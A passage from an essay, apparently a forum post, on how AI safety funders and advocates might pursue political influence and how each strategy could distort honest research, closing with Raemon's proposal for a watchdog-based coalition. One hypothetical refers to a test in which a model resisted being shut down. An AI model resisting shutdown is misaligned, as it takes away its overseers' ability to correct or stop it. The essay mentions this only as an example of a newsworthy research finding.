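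They could both be right about the shortage. A former Republican aide who hears that the largest donor is wary of conservative groups may take a job elsewhere. A year later, the grantmaker looks for conservative projects, finds few good ones, and truthfully reports that money isn't the problem. To break this cycle, other donors would have to publicly promise the money before the projects exist.

garrison points out that companies routinely give to both sides, and that groups rarely refuse money because the donor also funds their opponents. The exceptions are donors who have become partisan symbols, such as George Soros on the left and Charles Koch on the right. A donor can avoid becoming one partly by giving to conservatives early, before anyone has a reason to say the donations are meant to hide a partisan aim.

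Many employees of AI companies care about safety and expect to become very rich when their companies go public. Leicht worries that if they all give to the same few organisations, opponents will have an easy target to raise money against. He thinks this had already begun in the Bores race, after which party leaders in Congress encouraged members to say nothing about AI. He also thinks different politicians need different donors. A dissenting Republican might listen to someone who cares about AI safety, but not if that person has roots in the Democratic establishment, and a left-wing populist won't want help from a group with ties to AI companies.

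Leicht proposes building many separate groups with different politics and letting them compete. He accepts that they would sometimes fight one another in Congress, and prefers this to "a strong consensus on weakly-held beliefs". Those who favor concentrating the money argue that Democrats are the most likely to regulate technology, and that no Democrat can win without the support of unions, child safety groups and the public. Leicht replies that once politicians have a message they can defend, more money for bitter races achieves little. The 2026 election results don't contradict him, but the effect of money was hard to separate from the effects of party and incumbency.

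Separate groups would have to be independent in practice. If one donor funds both a conservative group that calls AI a threat to the family and a progressive group that calls it a tool of billionaires, a journalist will eventually discover the shared funding, and both audiences may feel tricked. The donor could reduce this risk by disclosing the grants and letting the groups disagree with each other in public.

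### What each strategy would do to honest research

A strategy that helps pass a law can still damage the research the law depends on. Researchers may be especially vulnerable to this. According to *Understanding Public Opinion in Debates over Biomedical Research*, when party leaders openly disagree about a policy, graduates tend to split along party lines more than less educated people do, because they are better at recognising what their own side thinks. This doesn't necessarily mean they reason worse, but readers of a technical forum will probably be among the first to notice which party a result helps.

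Careful bipartisanship requires little of most researchers, because few technical results favour a party, but it puts pressure on them when one does. Suppose a researcher finds that the AI system a federal agency uses is easy to hijack. An advocacy group that has spent a year building ties with the administration may ask her to wait, or to publish only alongside something that embarrasses the other party, for reasons unrelated to whether she is right. Similarly, a group anxious to keep its distance from AI ethics might prefer her to leave racial bias out of a paper on model failures.

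Keeping attention low is worse for research, since the results the public most needs to hear are often those that would make the news. A test in which a model resisted being shut down would attract the attention that supporters of quiet lawmaking want to avoid. If they persuaded the researchers to brief a few congressional staff instead of publishing, nobody else could check the experiment. It is also too late to keep AI out of public view, because voters have just been through an election about it. The strategy now suits only dull subjects that few people would read about anyway, such as licensing auditors or standardizing accident reports.

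Building public pressure tempts advocates to silence researchers whose findings are reassuring. If only a frightened public can move the president, a researcher who shows that a model is less dangerous than people feared makes the campaign harder. But if, as garrison argues, a popular cause can survive an endorsement from a politician whom half the country dislikes, it should also survive a correction. Anyone who accepts that argument has little reason to silence her, and researchers can keep publishing whatever they find while politicians make the speeches.

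Alliances put the most subjects off limits. An advocate who needs support from a data centre's neighbours would rather not hear that the centre uses less water than they claim. If she also needs trade unions, she won't welcome a forecast that AI will replace few workers, and if she needs national conservatives, she may keep quiet about the case for a treaty. Leicht fears that a law written to please so many allies would leave out extinction risk. People could stop discussing that risk in the same way, without anyone deciding that they should.

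Researchers can also become associated with what their allies say. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman to run its public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, according to Transformer, after clips circulated in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race would be to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the labs down. The center protected its reputation by acting quickly, which it could do because he was an employee, but it couldn't have dismissed an allied union or protest movement.

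### A coalition built on honesty

In *A high integrity/epistemics political coalition?* (2025), the LessWrong moderator Raemon wanted political power without these costs. He had once donated to Carrick Flynn, an effective altruist who ran for Congress, but felt uneasy because the main argument for Flynn was that he belonged to the movement. He later gave $7,000 to Bores with more confidence, because Bores had got an AI safety law through a legislature. He proposed a lasting group of donors and voters who would support candidates based on that kind of evidence.

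He thought the main danger was what he calls a mutual reputation alliance, in which people recommend one another and keep quiet about one another's faults. The people who know whether a candidate keeps promises have usually worked with her, so they are often in one themselves, and powerful people may punish anyone who talks. The politicians' supporters then keep quiet too. Newcomers don't hear the criticism, so they may take a good reputation at face value.

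Raemon suggested several defences:

- Independent watchdogs would look into candidates privately during early fundraising and publish their findings afterwards.
- Watchdogs would work as individuals, so that none of them had to protect an organisation's reputation.
- Other people would do the rallying, because inspiring a crowd and judging a candidate fairly take different habits of mind.
- Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, would estimate whether a candidate will keep particular promises.

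Watchdogs would give most weight to evidence that is hard to fake. A politician who has taken a politically damaging stand on principle, or passed a useful bill, has given stronger evidence than a politician who says sensible things in private. Public promises fall in between. Breaking them sometimes seems to hurt politicians, though one reader doubted that it hurts them much. Britain's Liberal Democrats pledged in 2010 to oppose higher university fees, joined a government that tripled them, and fell from 57 seats to 8 at the next election, though voters had other reasons to be angry with that government.

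Someone whom a watchdog calls dishonest may sue, and Raemon hadn't worked out who would pay for the defence. Honest members may also still disagree about the group's goals, such as whether to support a Republican who votes for every AI safety bill and against abortion rights. Raemon would have watchdogs report on each cause separately, so that donors could decide for themselves. This works for donations, but the group would still split if it had to choose one party as a partner.

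He insisted most firmly that the coalition stay separate from the forum where its members argue. LessWrong, he wrote, "definitely should not be synonymous with a political agenda". He was fine with posts arguing that a candidate would do good or harm, but wary of posts that try to change what members feel free to say, such as a statement of support for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Because many members agree with the book, such a statement can gather a long list of signatures, which makes it harder for the next person to publish a criticism. By the same standard, someone who gave $7,000 to Bores should be able to post that part of his law was badly drafted, and the other donors should want to read it.
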